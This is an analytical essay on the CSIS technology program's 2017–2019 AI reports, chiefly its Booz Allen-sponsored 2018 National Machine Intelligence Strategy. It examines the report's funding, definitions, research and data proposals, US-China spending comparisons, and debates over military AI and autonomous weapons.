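# The CSIS technology program's early AI reports and its 2018 National Machine Intelligence Strategy

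## The program, its authors and the term "machine intelligence"

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is a nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C., that works mainly on defense, regional security and the world economy. David Abshire and Admiral Arleigh Burke founded it in 1962. On March 1, 2018, the CSIS technology program launched *A National Machine Intelligence Strategy for the United States*. William Carter, the program's deputy director, wrote the report with William Crumpler and three employees of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. "Machine intelligence" was their term for artificial intelligence (AI).

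In their summary, Carter, Crumpler, Kinnucan and colleagues wrote that many countries were already making policy for machine intelligence and investing in it to get ahead of their competitors. They wanted the United States to respond with one coordinated strategy for research and development, industrial specialization and the technology's social effects. The report is one of a small number of AI pieces the program produced between 2017 and 2019, several years before CSIS had an AI center.

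### The program and its people

James Andrew Lewis, who ran the program, had been a diplomat and a senior official at the Departments of State and Commerce, where he worked on high-tech exports, encryption and satellites. According to his CSIS profile, he also helped create the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which exporting countries coordinate their controls on arms and on civilian technology with military uses. According to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), Carter had worked in Goldman Sachs's Investment Strategy Group, and at CSIS he studied cyber conflict, encryption, surveillance and data rules as well as AI. Both men came to AI from security and technology policy, and the program's texts treat it mostly as a matter of national power and growth. Carter later moved to Google, where the International Institute of Communications (IIC) lists him as global policy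 lead for responsible AI.

The program has gone by several names, which makes its work harder to trace. In January 2014 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) introduced Lewis as director of the Strategic Technologies Program. Another USCC biography, undated, lists him as director of the "Technology and Public Policy Program", a name that CSIS had also put on a 2007 book about China's information technology industry. From late 2017 to September 2019, the period of the AI texts, CSIS used "Technology Policy Program". It then went back to the 2014 name. Lewis was directing the Strategic Technologies Program in an undated speaker's biography for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, probably from 2022, and CSIS still listed a program of that name on its *Artificial Intelligence* page in June 2026. The name changes happened at some point between these dates.

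The Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies is a separate body, not another renaming of the technology program. CSIS (2023) announced it on April 3, 2023, with a $5 million commitment from Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee. Its first director was Gregory Allen, who had come to CSIS the year before from the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Carter, by then at Google, spoke on the governance panel at the center's launch conference (2023) that May. CSIS now calls it the Wadhwani AI Center, and the technology program continues.

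### The program's writing on AI

Its main AI texts from before the Wadhwani Center are these:

- **Late 2017.** In a commentary on jobs and the AI race, *The Plan to Build the Jobs of the Future...*, Carter argued that the Trump administration and the Republican Congress were damaging the country's advantages in education, immigration and investment.
- **January 9, 2018.** Carter gave written testimony to a House Armed Services subcommittee, *Chinese Advances in Emerging Technologies and their Implications for U.S. National Security*, covering AI alongside quantum technology, cyber operations and anti-satellite weapons.
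- **March 1, 2018.** The program launched the national strategy report.
- **2018.** Lewis published *Waiting for Skynet*, an essay against apocalyptic fears of AI. He had written a shorter version for the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range assessments for the US government.
- **September 2019.** Carter and Crumpler (2019), in *Smart Money on Chinese Advances in AI*, assessed how far China had come toward its official AI goals.

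Between that study and the opening of the Wadhwani Center, CSIS's Technology and Intelligence Task Force also published papers on AI. *The Intelligence Edge* examines how AI, cloud computing and advanced sensors could help US intelligence agencies. *The Analytic Edge* focuses more narrowly on the analysts who turn raw intelligence into assessments. It is unclear whether these papers count as the technology program's own work.

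### Who wrote the 2018 report, and who paid

Three of the report's five authors worked at Booz Allen. Emma Kinnucan was a lead associate, Kirsten Lloyd was an associate in the Strategic Innovation Group, and Josh Elliot was the director of machine intelligence. Booz Allen also paid for the work. CSIS disclosed this in its invitation to the launch, where it thanked the firm for making the project possible but did not say how much the firm had paid. George Leopold wrote more directly in the trade publication AIwire's *Report Calls for U.S. AI Strategy Based on Trust* that Booz Allen had "underwritten" the study. Carter, Elliot and Kinnucan appeared at the launch with a law professor and a vice president of the chipmaker NVIDIA.

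Booz Allen sells AI services to the US government. In October 2019, Booz Allen (2019) announced cybersecurity work for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office where Allen later worked before joining CSIS. In June 2020, Booz Allen (2020) announced a five-year, $800 million contract to supply the same office with AI services for its warfighting projects. Both deals came after the report and don't prove anything about how its authors drafted it, but they indicate the market that a federal AI strategy could open to such a company. Booz Allen had a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, because it sponsored the report, employed most of its authors and had that much to gain.

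CSIS publications carry a standard statement that CSIS "does not take specific policy positions" and that the views in each text belong solely to its authors. The 2018 report therefore does not represent an official CSIS position. The statement does little to address the conflict of interest, and arguably makes it worse, because it attributes the report's views to five people, three of whom worked for the sponsor. The 2019 China study also had corporate backers, including Microsoft, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, but their money was general support for a series of studies, and none of their employees was an author.

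The disclosed facts cover the funding and the job titles, but not who drafted which chapter or whether Booz Allen could review or veto the text, so it is unclear whether the sponsor changed what the report recommended. The recommendations suited the firm, since a large technology contractor could hope for business from each. As Leopold summarized them, they included federal money for long-term research, attention to national security uses, and government work with industry on testing and certifying AI systems.

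But Carter had asked for much of this under his own name. In his January 2018 testimony he called for a national strategy, more public research money, investment in skills, open data and faster military adoption of commercial technology. He seems to have been working on the sponsored report by then, because he twice used the abbreviation "MI" without explaining it, in "MI projects" and "human/MI collaboration". The 2017 commentary is a better comparison, because in it he wrote only of "AI" and was already urging Republican leaders to adopt a national strategy for it. The central idea was therefore probably Carter's before it was the sponsor's. It is unclear whether Booz Allen affected the report's emphasis or kept anything out of it.

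### What "machine intelligence" meant

The 2018 *National Machine Intelligence Strategy* defined machine intelligence as "perform[ing] tasks normally requiring human intelligence", as quoted by AIwire. Elliot defined it more narrowly in an interview for Defense One's *Needed: U.S. machine intelligence strategy*, which paraphrased him as saying that the term refers to machines that augment humans to accomplish a specific task. He said he avoided the term "AI" because it "often connotes 'killer robots'" and he and his coauthors wanted to cool the rhetoric.

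Both definitions cover a system that helps a person. Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in April 2017, used computer vision to sift surveillance video for analysts who had been watching screens for up to eleven hours at a time. The software meets the report's definition because it does work that used to need a trained person, and it meets Elliot's because it helps a person with one particular job.

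The two definitions differ on systems that act alone. A program that buys and sells shares without anyone approving each order is machine intelligence in the report's sense, because judging when to trade normally takes human intelligence. Elliot's version, read naturally, excludes the program because no one is doing the task for the machine to augment. If the program counts as augmenting the firm that owns it, then an autonomous weapon augments the general who deploys it, and "augmenting" no longer rules anything out.

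The report needs the broad definition of machine intelligence. Its authors discussed automated trading and its link to sudden market crashes, and CSIS advertised the launch with driverless cars and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. None of these is a tool for assisting analysts. Read charitably, Elliot may have been describing only the uses he favored at the time, since he said in the same interview that the military should stick for now to narrow and often tedious analytical work. That policy is reasonable, but using it to define machine intelligence would wrongly exclude the hardest safety questions.

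The choice of term may also be the clearest sign of Booz Allen's influence on the report. Elliot was the firm's director of machine intelligence, and the firm also had a machine intelligence team. Carter wrote "AI" in his 2017 commentary and returned to it in 2019, and Lewis used it throughout his essay. Ordinary collaboration would explain the choice as well as pressure from a sponsor would. The two terms are interchangeable, since Carter and Crumpler's 2019 definition of AI, systems that can do what "previously could only be accomplished by humans", is nearly the same as the 2018 definition of machine intelligence.

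Most of the systems at issue rely on machine learning. An algorithm finds patterns in a large set of data and uses them to build a model, so a programmer doesn't have to write out the rules for the task. The model then makes predictions or decisions about new cases. The technique was old by 2018, as Carter and Crumpler pointed out, but only in the preceding decade had faster processors and much more data made it powerful enough for practical problems.

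### Washington's 2016 reports and Beijing's 2017 plan

The United States already had an AI policy when Carter and his coauthors began. The Obama administration had published two reports in October 2016. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the two, broadly surveyed the technology and what government should do about it. It came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Carter's testimony took from it the figure of $1.1 billion in federal AI research spending in 2015.

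The other was the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. It had seven strategies: long-term research, collaboration between humans and AI, ethical and legal questions, safety and security, shared public datasets, standards and benchmarks, and a better understanding of the research workforce.

Elliot told Defense One that the 2016 framework "has kind of gone stale", and Leopold (2018), in *A new strategy for machine intelligence*, identified the research plan as the outdated document. It was outdated mostly because China had issued its own strategy and Canada, France and the United Kingdom had announced theirs. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had also declared that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

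Elliot's word "stale" is hard to defend as a criticism of the 2016 plan's contents, because long-term research, public data, skills, safety and standards all reappear in the 2018 recommendations. The criticism is stronger if he meant the plan's scope. The plan covered research, and he and his coauthors wanted a strategy that also covered industry, defense, education and health care. By 2019 Carter and Crumpler were making a different complaint, that the US government's commitment to the Obama-era ideas had been "largely rhetorical". They were criticizing a lack of money and follow-through, which a newer document would not have fixed.

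China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, with a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 China was to make major breakthroughs in basic theory, lead the world in some technologies and applications, and have a core industry worth more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030 it was to be the world's main center of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

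Carter and Crumpler identified four goals in the plan. China was to become the center of fundamental AI research, lead in applied research and new products, build an industry that dominates global markets, and use AI to make its traditional industries more efficient. They warned American readers not to think of the plan as Soviet-style command. Chinese officials and technologists had repeatedly told them that such plans guide and signal to private companies, especially the large internet firms, rather than directly control them. They also found that the plan "draws heavily" on concepts from the two American reports of 2016. Elliot considered the framework in those reports stale, but it had shaped much of the Chinese plan that he and his coauthors wanted the United States to answer.

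## What the national strategy was for: research, workforce and data

Carter wanted the United States to respond to China's plan without copying it. In his January 2018 testimony, he described a national strategy as a "common understanding of the strategic goals of the nation" and of how every lever of government could support them. He contrasted this with central planning, in which an authority decides who should build what. Under such a strategy, the president and Congress would agree on a goal, such as keeping the American lead in AI, and the officials responsible for budgets, taxes, schools and visas would each check whether their decisions helped or hurt it.

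In a November 2017 commentary for CSIS, Carter described what happened without a national strategy. The Trump administration created a $200 million fund for education in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) while proposing to cut $9 billion from the Department of Education. House Republicans proposed a tax reform meant to encourage businesses to create skilled jobs, but it also taxed university endowments, which pay for research and professorships, and ended tax breaks for students. Carter warned that some graduate students' taxes could rise by as much as 300 percent.

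The proposal to tax endowments is a good example of a government working against itself, but a strategy might not have fixed it. The Republicans who wrote it presumably knew about the tax, and they cared more about other things. In that situation, a statement of shared goals helps only if someone can enforce it when the budget is written, and Carter didn't want "elaborate coordination mechanisms".

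Carter saw advantages in China's system. In 2014 Beijing issued guidelines for its chip industry and set up an investment fund, which had provided more than $20 billion by the time he testified. Chinese chip revenue grew by almost 20 percent in 2017, compared with 3.4 percent in the rest of the world. Carter credited the policy for this growth but warned that central planning wastes money and distorts markets.

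In 2019, Carter and Crumpler found that China's AI plan mostly signaled priorities to private companies, which was close to the "common understanding" Carter had recommended to Congress. China's plan had stronger incentives behind it, because local officials competed for promotion by advancing Chinese AI, and their cities provided much of the government investment.

The strategy's goal was largely economic. *Artificial intelligence-based warfare is the new space race among nations*, an extract from the 2018 report published by ThePrint, predicted that a country's wealth would increasingly depend on how well it developed machine intelligence and used it across the economy. It noted that the technology sector already directly produced 7.5 percent of American GDP and provided more than 7 million jobs. The report's main domestic proposals were for research money, skills and data. The Center for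 Data Innovation (2018), another Washington think tank, based its own national AI strategy on the same inputs that December.

### Research

According to AIwire, the 2018 report asked the government to fund long-term research in areas where companies have little incentive to invest. Carter had argued in his testimony that corporate researchers often work only on projects with immediate and guaranteed commercial uses. Basic research may take 20 to 30 years to pay off, if it ever does, and he said few companies will wait that long. The government can wait, and the research it funds sometimes leads to something as important as the internet. But Carter thought the federal commitment was "flagging", and noted that the administration's proposed budget would have cut the National Science Foundation's AI research by 10 percent.

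The standard economic argument for this, as Borges and Deng explain in CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, is that research benefits many people besides those who pay for it, so companies do less of it than would be best for society. The long-term figures also support Carter. Federal research spending fell from about 1.2 percent of GDP in 1976 to around 0.7 percent in 2018, according to *The American AI Century* (2019), a set of proposals from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

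His view of companies has held up less well. Borges and Deng acknowledge that private money largely funded the recent breakthroughs in AI, and put American private investment at more than $109 billion in 2024. Much of that money went into expensive models with uncertain returns. The case for public funding is now stronger for work that companies have less reason to do, and Borges and Deng name privacy, cybersecurity and interpretability (the study of how AI models reach their outputs). They also note that federal agencies paid for much of the early work on neural networks and machine learning that companies later built on.

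Elliot, the Booz Allen coauthor, suggested to Defense One that the government could fund a research consortium with industry through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx) and, for universities, the National Science Foundation. DARPA and the foundation are obvious choices, since both fund research that may fail, but DIUx is an odd one. The Pentagon created it to get around slow contracting and bring commercial technology into the military quickly, which has little to do with research that might produce results in 2045. Carter's own list was DARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies (IARPA) and the national laboratories.

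Neither man gave a figure for the total. CNAS did in December 2019, proposing that federal spending on AI research rise to $25 billion a year by fiscal 2025, five times the level for fiscal 2020. It wanted the increase phased in so that agencies would have time to plan, with priority for risky basic science. To show that the country could afford it, CNAS calculated that $25 billion was less than 19 percent of the research budget the president had requested for fiscal 2020. It also compared the sum with the cost of the Manhattan Project, $23 billion in 2018 dollars, but that was the total over five years, and CNAS was proposing $25 billion a year. Neither comparison explains why AI research needed $25 billion rather than $10 billion or $40 billion.

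Federal spending fell far short of such figures. According to Borges and Deng, the government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defense AI research in fiscal 2025, when a commission set up by Congress had called for $16 billion. The CNAS target isn't directly comparable because it included defense. Still, $3.3 billion is more than three times what the White House requested for fiscal 2020, which suggests that federal support for AI research grew after Carter's warning, but much more slowly than the strategists wanted.

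### American and Chinese spending

As evidence that the United States was falling behind, Carter told Congress that two Chinese cities, Xiangtan and Tianjin, had together pledged $7 billion, while the US government had spent $1.1 billion in 2015. He presented the pledges as a response to China's July 2017 plan, but one of the two newspaper articles he cited for them dates from May 2017, so at least some of the money was probably pledged before the plan.

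Carter and Crumpler made a similar comparison in 2019. They put American government spending that year at less than $5 billion, "even by the most generous estimates". They compared this with $15 billion from Shanghai and $16 billion from Tianjin, both over ten years, along with $5 billion from one province and $2 billion from Beijing. They concluded that even a small sample of Chinese investments "quickly surpasses" the American total.

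The trouble is that the American figures cover one year and the largest Chinese ones cover ten. Converting the pledges to yearly amounts changes the picture:

| Chinese pledges | Total | Per year | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiangtan and Tianjin (2018 testimony) | $7 billion | $0.7 billion, if over ten years | $1.1 billion (2015) |
| Shanghai and Tianjin (2019 study) | $31 billion | $3.1 billion | under $5 billion (2019) |
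| The same two, one province and Beijing | $38 billion | $3.8 billion, if all over ten years | under $5 billion (2019) |

Carter gave no period for the $7 billion, and he and Crumpler gave none for the province's or Beijing's spending, so the ten-year assumption may be wrong for those sums. The 2019 total would exceed $5 billion a year only if the province and Beijing spent their $7 billion within about three and a half years. The American figure also includes multi-year spending, $2 billion for a new DARPA program. When both countries' spending is counted per year, the Chinese lead of nearly eight to one shrinks to rough parity.

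Even the yearly figures measure different things. In *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (2020), Colvin, Liu and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses warned that comparing the Tianjin fund with US federal research spending was likely to mislead. The fund covered several years, did not come from the central government, did not focus on research and did not appear to consist of money actually spent. Beijing's $2 billion was for an AI park, and the US government's definition of research spending excludes ordinary office buildings.

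Much of the announced Chinese money is in "guidance funds", which are essentially state-backed venture capital. A government puts in a small amount, asks companies and private investors for much more, and invests the total in businesses. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, explained why the announcements overstate the results. The private money often fails to arrive, and by late 2018 the funds had raised no more than a third of what they had announced. Managers also have reasons to prefer safe investments, so the capital often goes to established companies or industrial parks. A fair comparison would include American venture capital, and Acharya and Arnold expected such a comparison to favor the United States.

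They also tried to estimate the Chinese government's spending on AI research and development, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They searched grants from China's main funder of basic research and estimated that about 1 to 3 percent of the money went to AI. For applied research and development, they reviewed official calls for proposals and put the AI share at 3 to 10 percent. They applied these shares to the Chinese finance ministry's 2018 research and development totals and added a much rougher guess for the military. The result was a few billion dollars, or closer to $10 billion at most. They asked readers to trust only the order of magnitude. The US government planned to spend about $5 billion in fiscal 2020, four-fifths of it on defense.

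The CSET estimate may be too high. Colvin and colleagues examined a larger set of the same applied programs, using the US government's definition of AI research, and found an AI share of 0.7 percent. Applying that share would cut the largest part of the estimate by at least three-quarters, but they thought it unsafe to extrapolate from a few programs to the whole country. They identified $138 million in Chinese civilian spending that was potentially comparable with American figures, called it a lower bound, and concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the national total from public data.

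Research is cheaper in China, so equal spending would buy more of it there. CSIS's *Competing with China's Public R&D Model* quotes an estimate that $100,000 of research spending pays for 2.3 researchers at a Chinese firm, more than double the American number. The balance may also have shifted since 2019. The security company Recorded Future judged in early 2025 that China's government-led funding for AI probably exceeded that of American federal and state governments, although private investment in the United States was far larger.

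The comparison was a poor argument for Carter's proposal in any case. He wanted more basic research, which Acharya and Arnold found made up only a small fraction of China's public spending on AI. The Chinese city pledges were industrial policy. They might have been a reason for the United States to subsidize AI companies, which Carter didn't recommend, but they had little bearing on how much the country should spend on discoveries that take 30 years to pay off. His argument that companies neglect such research would hold even if China spent nothing.

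### Workforce

According to AIwire, the 2018 report called for a workforce program specifically for machine intelligence, with more computer science education and training in skills such as programming and building AI models. The immediate problem was a shortage of specialists, and universities were losing the people who could train more. Carter told Congress that universities under financial pressure could not match the salaries companies offered machine learning experts. CNAS later made the same point, noting that federal grants to universities had fallen from $45.5 billion in 2011 to $40.9 billion in 2017.

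In his testimony, Carter also argued that "STEM" was the wrong category for education policy because it was both too broad and too narrow. It was too broad because it grouped fields with shortages, such as AI and data science, with fields like chemistry and biotechnology, where he said there were significant surpluses. A program can therefore meet its goal of producing more STEM graduates by training chemists who can't find work. This useful criticism applies to CNAS, which still framed much of its education plan around STEM but wanted more teaching specifically about AI.

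He thought STEM was too narrow because it left out the abilities people would need most as automation spread. The "hard skills" that STEM advocates valued would be "the first to be automated", while critical thinking, empathy and communication would become more valuable. He therefore wanted advanced technical training for the people who would build and run the technology, and basic digital literacy with a strong dose of the liberal arts for everyone else. His position is compatible with the report's emphasis on programming only if programming is for the specialists, since it would be strange to teach the whole workforce a skill he expected machines to take over soon.

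Carter had already worried about the shortage of specialists in 2017. Google was developing AutoML, a program in which machine learning algorithms write other machine learning algorithms, partly because qualified people were so scarce. Carter argued that cutting support for computer science students would worsen the shortage and give companies more reason to automate even high-end digital jobs. A shortage does create that incentive, but his argument leaves out that training more AI experts, while relieving the shortage, also puts more people to work on automating the field.

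The prediction about hard skills was half right. AI systems now write a great deal of software, so technical training has not protected programming from automation. Carter guessed that tools like AutoML were "years or decades away" from wide use, and "decades" now looks too cautious. But the same language models also draft letters, summarize arguments and hold conversations. They became useful at communication, which Carter considered a safe soft skill, at about the same time as programming.

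How many people employers want depends on more than whether a machine can do the task. Cheaper software can increase the demand for software, and someone still has to decide what a program should do and check that it does it. Checking takes both technical knowledge and critical thinking, so Carter's line between hard and soft skills is difficult to draw in programming, where it matters most.

### Data

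Machine learning needs examples, and governments hold many of them, including weather measurements, traffic counts and medical records. Under an open data policy, agencies publish such records in a form that anyone's software can read. The 2018 report recommended publishing more of them, AIwire reported, with privacy protections and standards to improve data quality. CNAS later explained that the biggest gains would go to startups and university researchers, who often lack the data that large companies collect from their customers.

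Quality standards matter because a model learns the errors in its examples. If one hospital records weight in pounds and another in kilograms, and neither labels the unit, a model trained on both will learn false patterns. Privacy is harder, because the details that make a medical record useful for training can also identify the patient. The National Machine Intelligence Strategy cited the 2017 censure of Google's DeepMind for mishandling British patient records in medical AI work. Removing more detail makes a dataset safer to publish but usually less useful, so a policy that promises both privacy and quality has to specify how much of one to give up for the other.

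Carter also testified that China, with 1.4 billion people, would hold 20 percent of the world's data by 2020 and 30 percent by 2030, which he called "a huge advantage" in developing AI. He took the forecast from a 2017 CNAS report by Elsa Kania. But he said that Facebook alone had more than 2 billion users, and that American companies had a head start in the market for the other 70 percent of the world's data. Their users were also spread across many countries, whereas Chinese companies' data came almost entirely from Chinese consumers.

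The reply is stronger than the warning, because a model trained on one country's shoppers or drivers may do badly elsewhere, and more data of the same kind won't necessarily help. But both treat data as a single stock divided among countries. Security video adds a great deal to a country's share of the world's data without helping a system that reads X-rays. The fact that data exists in a country also doesn't mean that companies there can use it.

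By 2019 Carter and Crumpler had largely shifted their focus from the quantity of data to whether it was usable. They found that Chinese companies had built enormous consumer databases and world-leading apps to go with them, which partly supports the idea that scale helps. But in traditional industries they found little digitization, data of uncertain quality and limited variety, and barriers to obtaining public data. In one survey of Chinese manufacturers, nearly 90 percent were still in the early stages of digitizing their operations.

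Carter also saw foreign privacy law as a threat to the American advantage. He told Congress that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), due to take effect in May 2018, was among the policies that "target U.S. companies' ability to compete". He wanted the U.S. government to fight such policies and to use trade agreements to keep data flowing across borders, while balancing this against "legitimate concerns" about privacy.

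"Target" is too strong, because the GDPR also applies to European companies and gives people rights over their personal data whoever holds it. The law burdened American firms heavily because they held so much of Europe's data, but that alone does not make it protectionist. Carter's position also fits poorly with the report he published seven weeks later. The report warned that weak governance could destroy public trust in machine intelligence, and noted that Canada, France and Britain had included privacy among the norms in their national strategies. If people need that trust before they will share their data, strong privacy law may help the industry in the long run.

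The volume of a country's data has not been decisive so far. The leading language models were trained mostly on text and code that developers in many countries could collect, much of it from the public internet, and a large domestic population gave no special access to it. Computing power has been a more obvious constraint, and the Americans have a large lead in spending on it. The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* cites an estimate that major American technology companies will make $791 billion in capital investments in 2026, compared with $118 billion for their Chinese counterparts.

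Data may matter more for machines that work in the physical world. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how openly available models let Chinese firms deploy AI cheaply in factories, logistics networks and robotics. Those firms can record how machines grip, sort and fail, which is data that rivals cannot gather from the internet. If robots turn out to need such records, Carter's warning about scale may still prove right, though China's advantage would come from its factories rather than its consumers.

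## Military uses, autonomous weapons and safety

### Algorithmic warfare and Project Maven

Carter and his coauthors expected machine intelligence to change how armies make decisions as well as what weapons they carry. In the extract that ThePrint published, they described a shift from "informatised warfare", which depends on networks and data, to "algorithmic warfare", in which software does more of the analysis and deciding. Militaries were already investing in drone swarms, driverless supply convoys and remote medical care. They thought the most transformative use might be in command and control, the systems and people through which a military gathers information, decides and gives orders. Software could devise new strategies, anticipate an enemy's tactics, speed up surveillance and coordinate many scattered units. They warned that "human thinkers may be unable to keep up" as more decisions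 happened at machine speed.

Elliot more modestly advised keeping to narrow analytical tasks for now. Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video project, fits that advice. The software picks out objects in the footage, and an analyst decides what they mean. The Pentagon released the first Maven algorithms at the end of 2017, and engineers could update them almost daily. Graham Gilmer, who worked on machine intelligence at Booz Allen, told Defense One that such projects were "not even close to pulling the trigger".

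The advice was sensible for such new software, but errors in a narrow task can still have serious consequences. If the software labels a farm truck as a missile launcher, and the analyst has forty other labels to check that hour, the mistake may reach the officer who orders a strike. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported the same worry from a Washington hearing that September.

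Maven's scope also widened. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, describes the project's successor, the Maven Smart System, as software for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026, the deputy secretary of defense made the system a formal program and effectively the central part of the Pentagon's effort to connect its command systems.

The 2018 forecast about command and control was right about the direction but, so far, less right about the specifics. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines video, satellite images and other feeds, keeps drones out of each other's way and helps tell friend from foe. This is coordination, the most ordinary item on the 2018 list, while people still choose the strategy.

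### Carter's argument against "never"

Elliot's "for now" leaves open what should make a military go further. Carter had proposed an answer in his January 2018 testimony, under a heading that warned against "dogmatic views" of autonomous weapons. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human making the decision. In 2016 the secretary of defense, Ashton Carter, had said that in the use of force there would "never be true autonomy". William Carter accepted this for the technology of the day, because people working with machines were "far more effective and reliable" in complex combat. He objected to making it permanent, and argued roughly as follows:

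1. Russia and China are unlikely to hold back, since they see fully autonomous weapons as a way to leapfrog the American military.
2. Such weapons could analyze and adapt to American tactics at machine speed, which might make American defenses ineffective.
3. A country that renounces the technology therefore gives its rivals an opening.
4. The Pentagon should invest in weapons that may one day work without a human in the loop, and its policy should be "not until they can outperform human/MI collaboration", including in "ethically acceptable choices about when to pull the trigger".

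The "never" that William Carter criticized came from a remark by Defense Secretary Ashton Carter, not from written policy. The directive in force at the time, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), set rules for developing and using autonomous functions. Ashton Carter had issued it himself as deputy secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). But the attitude William Carter criticized did exist in the Pentagon. A former official whose office later rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many people there believed it prohibited autonomous weapons.

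Carter's claim that China and Russia won't hold back rests on a single report about China's military, which is thin support for a claim that also covers Russia. Russia's conduct has nonetheless supported him. Bondar and Mande write in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia "has come closest", and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These statements conflict, but either way Russia isn't showing much restraint. China is harder to judge. In April 2018 it told a UN meeting that it favored banning the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development, and it defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would count.

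Chinese planners can make the same argument about the United States, and if both governments accept it, each confirms the other's fear. A treaty could in principle prevent this, but inspectors would struggle to enforce one because the difference between a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may be a software update.

Carter treated reacting quickly and adapting quickly as the same thing. Machines certainly react faster than people, but adapting is different. A model trained to recognize tanks may fail when the enemy covers them with something new, and people then have to notice the failure, collect new examples and retrain the model.

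The war in Ukraine suggests a better argument for autonomy than the one he made. Most drones need a continuous link to an operator, which jamming or distance can cut, so a weapon that can finish its mission after losing the link is useful even if it makes decisions no faster than its pilot. Drones also take a lot of people, with Bondar and Mande counting three to six for a single strike by one small drone.

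Renouncing a weapon does not always give rivals an opening. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and although the Soviet Union secretly kept making them, the American military was not noticeably weaker for it. Carter could fairly reply that germs are poor battlefield weapons and drones are very good ones. But a country can also neither renounce autonomous weapons nor field them, and instead study them in order to defend against them. Carter's third premise gives no reason to go further unless someone shows that the defense needs autonomous weapons of its own.

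Carter also thought that worrying about such weapons reaching criminals was "behind the times", because private individuals could already build simple ones cheaply. He cited *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 video in which, he wrote, a Berkeley professor had "ironically demonstrated" the point. The professor, Stuart Russell, helped make the video to argue for a ban. It dramatizes its makers' fears with actors and invented weapons, so it isn't evidence that anyone could build such a weapon in 2018. The 2018 report was more careful. It predicted that cheap commercial systems would give small groups new ways to attack, and used fake audio as its example.

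### Measuring the threshold

Carter's rule has an advantage over "never" because evidence could in principle satisfy it, though he didn't say what evidence would. The obvious method is to give the same missions to human-machine teams and to autonomous weapons, and compare how often each hits the right target and how often each harms people it shouldn't.

Serious mistakes are rare, so it takes many trials to measure how often they happen. Suppose the teams wrongly attack civilians in 1 of every 1,000 engagements. A weapon with the same error rate would complete 3,000 trials without a mistake about 5 percent of the time, so testers would need roughly 3,000 flawless trials to be 95 percent confident that the weapon was better. The trials would also have to resemble a battle against an enemy who is trying to confuse the weapon. And if engineers update the software almost daily, as they could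 with Maven, it's unclear how long any result stays valid.

Ethical performance is even harder to score. An autonomous weapon might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do but be much worse at recognizing when someone is surrendering. Whether it outperforms soldiers overall depends on how heavily each kind of error should count, which trials can't determine.

The rule also conflicts with the argument for it. If Russia fields a fast but careless weapon, Carter's premise about speed implies that the United States must "do the same" or lose its defenses, while his rule implies that it must wait until its own weapon makes acceptable choices. Early research probably makes this conflict less likely, but a policy on autonomous weapons matters most when the conflict does arise.

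He also didn't say who would answer for a wrongful killing. Investigators can ask what a soldier knew when he fired, but if a weapon chooses the target, the commander who sent it, the officials who approved it and the company that built it can each blame the others. Armies already hold commanders responsible for things they can't fully control, such as missiles and subordinates. This also works for autonomous weapons if the commander could reasonably predict what the weapon would do, but it works badly for a weapon promoted for its ability to adapt in ways nobody planned.

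Autonomous weapons also create a risk of escalation. In a stock market "flash crash", trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. CNAS (2018) compared this to a "flash war". One side's drone might misread a turn as an attack and fire, the other side's weapons might fire back within seconds, and both governments would learn about the battle after it had started. After the crash of May 2010, American regulators made exchanges pause trading in any stock whose price moved too far too fast, but nobody can impose a similar pause on both sides of a war.

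The main reply is that speed can also help defenders. For decades, warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because a sailor would be too slow, and these guns have not started wars. This is a good argument for automatic missile defenses, but it applies poorly to weapons that roam and choose human targets, because their mistakes are more likely to kill someone on the other side.

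### American policy since then

The United States has neither banned autonomous weapons nor adopted Carter's rule. As of the Congressional Research Service's March 2026 account, the Pentagon had last updated its directive in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can pick and attack targets on its own after someone switches it on, as Bondar and Mande explain in their paper for CSIS. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the procedures are meant to ensure that such weapons function as intended, operate within geographic limits and can be terminated. This is a lower bar than Carter's, because a weapon can function as intended and still make worse choices than a person with good software.

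In a memorandum signed on June 5, 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. Bondar and Mande want the new text to cover command software as well as drones and missiles, since the software that assigns targets may actually determine who is struck. They have a good point, and it follows from the 2018 forecast. If command and control is the most transformative use, a policy that covers only the weapon misses much of the problem.

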